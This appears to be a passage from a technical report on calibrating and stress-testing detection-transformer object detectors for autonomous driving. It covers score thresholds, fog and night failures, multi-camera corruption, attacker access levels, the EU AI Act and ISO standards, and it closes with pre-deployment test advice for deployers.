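Deployers need to evaluate the choice of threshold too, and the standard metrics are poor guides to it. In an example from Park and colleagues, choosing the threshold by average precision gives about 0.1, which keeps many duplicates, while choosing it by D-ECE gives about 0.9, which discards almost everything. They propose an object-level calibration error instead. For each real object, it averages the class probabilities of the retained boxes that overlap the object and squares the difference from the right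 answer. If one box gives a person a probability of 0.8, and no other class gets any, the error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Keeping a duplicate at 0.02 lowers the average to 0.41 and raises the error to 0.35. Missing the person gives an error of 1. With this measure, the best threshold is 0.27 for the same detector but about 0.5 for UP-DETR, so a threshold copied from another model can be a poor choice.

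Scores can also help identify whole images on which the detector does badly. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that detectors for safety-critical systems should be able to flag such scenes for a person. Park and colleagues compute a signal for this by taking the average score of the retained boxes and subtracting a multiple of the average score of the rest. For DINO, the signal's correlation with accuracy on each image was 0.61 on COCO, 0.44 on Cityscapes and 0.33 on Cityscapes with fog. Squaring these correlations shows that the signal accounts for 37% of the variation in accuracy on COCO but only 11% on Cityscapes with fog, where a driver would most need the warning.

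The scores still contain useful information in fog. When Park and colleagues used the labels to select the one box matched to each object, the average score of those boxes had a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy on all three datasets. A deployed system has no labels, so it has to estimate which boxes these are.

### Correcting the scores

Munir and colleagues developed Cal-DETR, a training method for improving calibration. It measures how much a query's class scores vary between decoder layers and reduces the scores that vary most. It also blends the scores of different objects during training to discourage extreme confidence. Deformable DETR's calibration error fell from 12.8 to 8.4 on COCO and from 19.5 to 11.9 on Cityscapes with fog, with no loss of mAP.

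Isotonic regression needs much less computation and works better if the right data is available. It uses held-out labelled images to learn a conversion table for a trained detector's scores. If boxes scored around 0.6 are correct 45% of the time, it changes 0.6 to 0.45. The conversion never reverses the order of two scores, so it leaves mAP almost unchanged. It also cannot recover a missed object.

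Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared the two approaches on COCO:

| Deformable DETR with | D-ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR training | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 |

The same correction works very well when fitted on images like those in the test, but is slightly worse than no correction when fitted on a different collection of everyday photographs. Deployers should therefore fit it on images from their own cameras, and they have reason to distrust it when conditions change.

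Kuzucu and colleagues also found that better training made Cal-DETR unnecessary on Cityscapes. Munir and colleagues had trained Deformable DETR on that dataset with settings designed for COCO, whose training set is about 40 times as large. Training Deformable DETR for four times as long on larger images raised its mAP from 26.8 to 36.1 and cut its calibration error from 13.8 to 2.9, compared with 4.0 for Cal-DETR with the same training. Part of the poor calibration in fog may therefore have come from an undertrained detector.

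### Choosing a threshold

If the scores are calibrated, a deployer can derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose that missing a real object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and that a box has a probability p of being real. Discarding the box has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it costs 1 − p. Keeping it is better when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose that if a missed pedestrian is 19 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should react to any detection with at least a 5% probability of being real. The rule fails if the detector's scores are wrong. For example, the car would ignore boxes that score 0.04 in fog but are real 10% of the time, even though it should react to them.

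Taylor and colleagues also measured how a fixed threshold performs when conditions change. They used YOLOv8x, which is not a transformer, but the same problem can arise with any detector whose scores shift. They set the threshold on clear days so that the detector missed 20% of the objects in an average image. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Getting back to 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on.

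Bad weather by day was much easier to handle. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed about 19% in every kind and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

DETR's limit of 100 queries caps how many objects lowering the confidence threshold can recover. Some of the extra boxes will be previously suppressed duplicates of objects the model has already reported.

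To choose each threshold, Taylor and colleagues used conformal risk control, which adds a margin for the size of the calibration set. With n labelled images and a target miss rate α, the threshold must satisfy

(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a target miss rate of 20%, the average miss rate must be at most 19.2% on 99 calibration images, or 11.1% on nine. The method then guarantees the target on average for new images if they come from the same conditions as the calibration images. The guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, the calibration images were taken during a week of sunshine and the new ones on a foggy morning.

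### Ten misses in a row

Most systems act on several frames rather than one. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and can estimate its position through a short gap, so an occasional miss may do no harm. How much tracking helps depends on whether misses in different frames are independent.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the misses are independent, but it approaches 10% if one obstruction causes all ten. At ten frames per second, ten misses last one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

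Even a small share of misses with lasting causes can largely determine the probability of a long run of misses. If something hides the pedestrian throughout in 1% of encounters, and independent misses bring the total per-frame miss rate to 10%, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 1%. That is 100 million times the probability if all misses were independent. The per-frame miss rate is the same in all three cases.

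Almost every difficulty tested on detection transformers tends to last. A parked car hides the same pedestrian in frame after frame, fog stays for hours, and a printed patch remains on the wall. Benchmarks of separate photographs, such as COCO, cannot measure how long a failure would last. A tracker does not help if the detector reports the wrong object, because it could follow that object without registering a gap. The detector reported the wrong object in most of the heavily occluded frames in He's video clips.

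A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that the steps after detection can also fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that Uber's test car had detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The system kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

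The crash shows that detecting an object repeatedly is not enough if the rest of the system can't use those detections. It happened two years before DETR, so it is not evidence about detection transformers. Crash reports seldom name the detector's architecture, so it is hard to compare how often different detector families fail on the road.

### Driving detectors with several cameras

Many driving detectors use DETR's object queries to place objects in three dimensions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) describes three influential ones. DETR3D represents each possible object around the car as a query and uses it to gather features from the camera images. PETR adds 3D position information to those features. BEVFormer builds a view of the scene from above and uses earlier frames as well.

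Using several cameras provides protection only if they fail separately. If two cameras each miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, both miss 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 10% of the time when the same fog causes both errors. Sharing information between views can also spread an error. Alam and colleagues put adversarial patches in three of seven camera views, which greatly reduced the combined system's accuracy.

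*RoboBEV* (2023) tested 26 camera-based detectors that build a view from above, using eight corruptions at three severities. An extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 models, three of which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the corruptions, Camera Crash and Frame Lost, have no equivalent in tests on single photographs. Camera Crash removes the images from some cameras, and Frame Lost removes images from some moments. A model that uses earlier frames may bridge a short gap, but it may also carry an old error forward.

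An average score over the whole scene can hide the danger of losing one camera. Suppose a detector with six cameras scores 36, with objects spread evenly around the car. Losing the front camera might lower the score to about 30, or 83% of the original, a drop similar to that from a mild blur. But the detector would miss almost everything in the direction the car was travelling. A useful test would score each direction separately.

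The extended version also proposes using a backbone from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to improve robustness. This fits the results on COCO-O, where detectors with large-scale pretraining performed best on unfamiliar images.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of PETR on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six camera views per scene. PETR's calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 8.6 on ordinary scenes to 13.0 on corrupted ones. The error of a lidar detector with the same kind of decoder rose from 15.5 to 22.5, so replacing cameras with lidar does not guarantee trustworthy scores in bad conditions.

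Their remedy uses the object queries themselves. It learns what the final query vectors look like when the detector is right, then adjusts the confidence of queries that look unfamiliar. These are some of PETR's calibration errors, with each correction fitted separately for every class:

| Correction | Ordinary scenes | Corrupted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 |
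| Isotonic regression with query familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 |

On corrupted scenes, corrections fitted to all classes together perform almost as badly as no correction, leaving an error of about 12. Beemelmanns and colleagues say this of ordinary corrections in general, but isotonic regression fitted by class does better. Adding the familiarity signal to class-wise isotonic regression makes little difference on these scenes. The signal helped more when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.6. Cal-DETR, designed for ordinary photographs, did not help PETR, whose error was 9.3 with it and 8.6 without.

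A correct detection in nuScenes can still be too imprecise to steer by. The benchmark compares the centres of the predicted and real objects, and Beemelmanns and colleagues count a detection as correct if the two are within 2 metres. A pedestrian placed 1.5 metres from her true position can therefore count as found, even though she could be on the road when the model places her on the pavement. When they also accounted for the distance, the error of the best-calibrated PETR on ordinary scenes was still above 22.

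### What each attack requires

White-box attacks leave almost every undefended detector useless, but most deployed systems do not give an attacker that much access. The main kinds of attack differ in what they require:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | A plausible target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box perturbation | the weights, and control of the image file | a website that runs a public model on uploads |
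| Transferred perturbation | a similar model, and control of the image file | a website that runs a private model |
| Search using the detector's scores | many attempts, and access to the scores | a paid detection service |
| Printed patch | a similar model, and access to the scene | a camera in a public place |

Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection if the model is a lightly modified version of a public one. Nazeri and colleagues found that PGD perturbations transferred between versions of DETR with almost no loss of effectiveness. A deployer that fine-tunes a public detector should assume that an attacker can build a close copy.

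For a car or a security camera, invisible perturbations are a less pressing threat than their effect on mAP suggests, because the attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the detector. Someone with that much access could replace the video with a recording of an empty road, which requires no knowledge of the detector. A perturbation would mainly be harder to notice. *RoboBEV* likewise describes worst-case attacks on driving detectors as difficult to implement in the real world, and corruptions as frequent.

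Printed patches require only access to the scene, so they matter more for cameras in public places. But there is still little evidence that they work on detection transformers outside digital tests. A patch on a moving person also has to keep working at changing distances and angles for long enough to defeat the tracker. In the attack literature, detectors score lowest under the attacks that are hardest to carry out against a car.

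### Laws and safety standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, and requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It sets no minimum score, perturbation budget or list of corruptions, so providers will have to justify their own choice of tests once these duties apply.

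Article 15 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles, which come under separate EU approval rules. The Act obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when adopting new vehicle approval rules. However, Article 15 can apply directly to a detector that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic.

Different industry standards cover different causes of failure in driving systems. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, including deliberate interference with a vehicle's systems. Studies of occlusion and corruption are most relevant to ISO 21448, and studies of attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. High retained accuracy on COCO would not satisfy either standard,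 because both require an analysis of the particular vehicle and the risks it faces.

### Tests before deployment

A deployer should begin with labelled images from its own cameras and divide them into calibration and test sets by place and day. If frames from the same minute of video appear in both sets, the results will look better than they should. The deployer should count misses and false alarms at the threshold the system will use, separately for each class, distance, degree of occlusion and kind of weather. The number of objects in each group also matters. The night images used by Mahin and colleagues contain only 22 trucks, yet trucks determine a quarter of the average score.

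Deployers should train a recent YOLO and a Faster R-CNN on the same data and run them through the same tests. Published rankings change with the backbone, the pretraining and the dataset, so they cannot show which family will do better on a particular camera. Deployers should also check calibration on a site or season not used to fit the scores. If the calibration error is much larger there, a fixed threshold will need a wide margin, or the system will need a way to detect the change and slow down.

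A test for lasting failures should count encounters with objects rather than frames. An hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames but may show only a few dozen pedestrians. For each pedestrian, the deployer can record the longest run of misses and whether the system reacted in time. If it reacted in time in all of n independent encounters, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 encounters therefore requires about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Rare conditions, such as snow at night, need their own count.

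The deployer can create some difficulties on purpose by switching off one camera at a time, dropping frames, dirtying a lens or parking a van in front of a crossing. These tests should run on the whole system, including the tracker and other sensors, and measure an outcome such as the distance at which the car begins to brake.

Adversarial tests should match the access an attacker could get. If outsiders can submit image files, the deployer should attack its own model with several objectives, including one that makes every object disappear, and increase the maximum perturbation size gradually from zero. If outsiders can change only the scene in front of the camera, the deployer should print adversarial patches optimized against its own model, film them at the distances and angles that matter, and repeat the test with plain grey squares of the same size.
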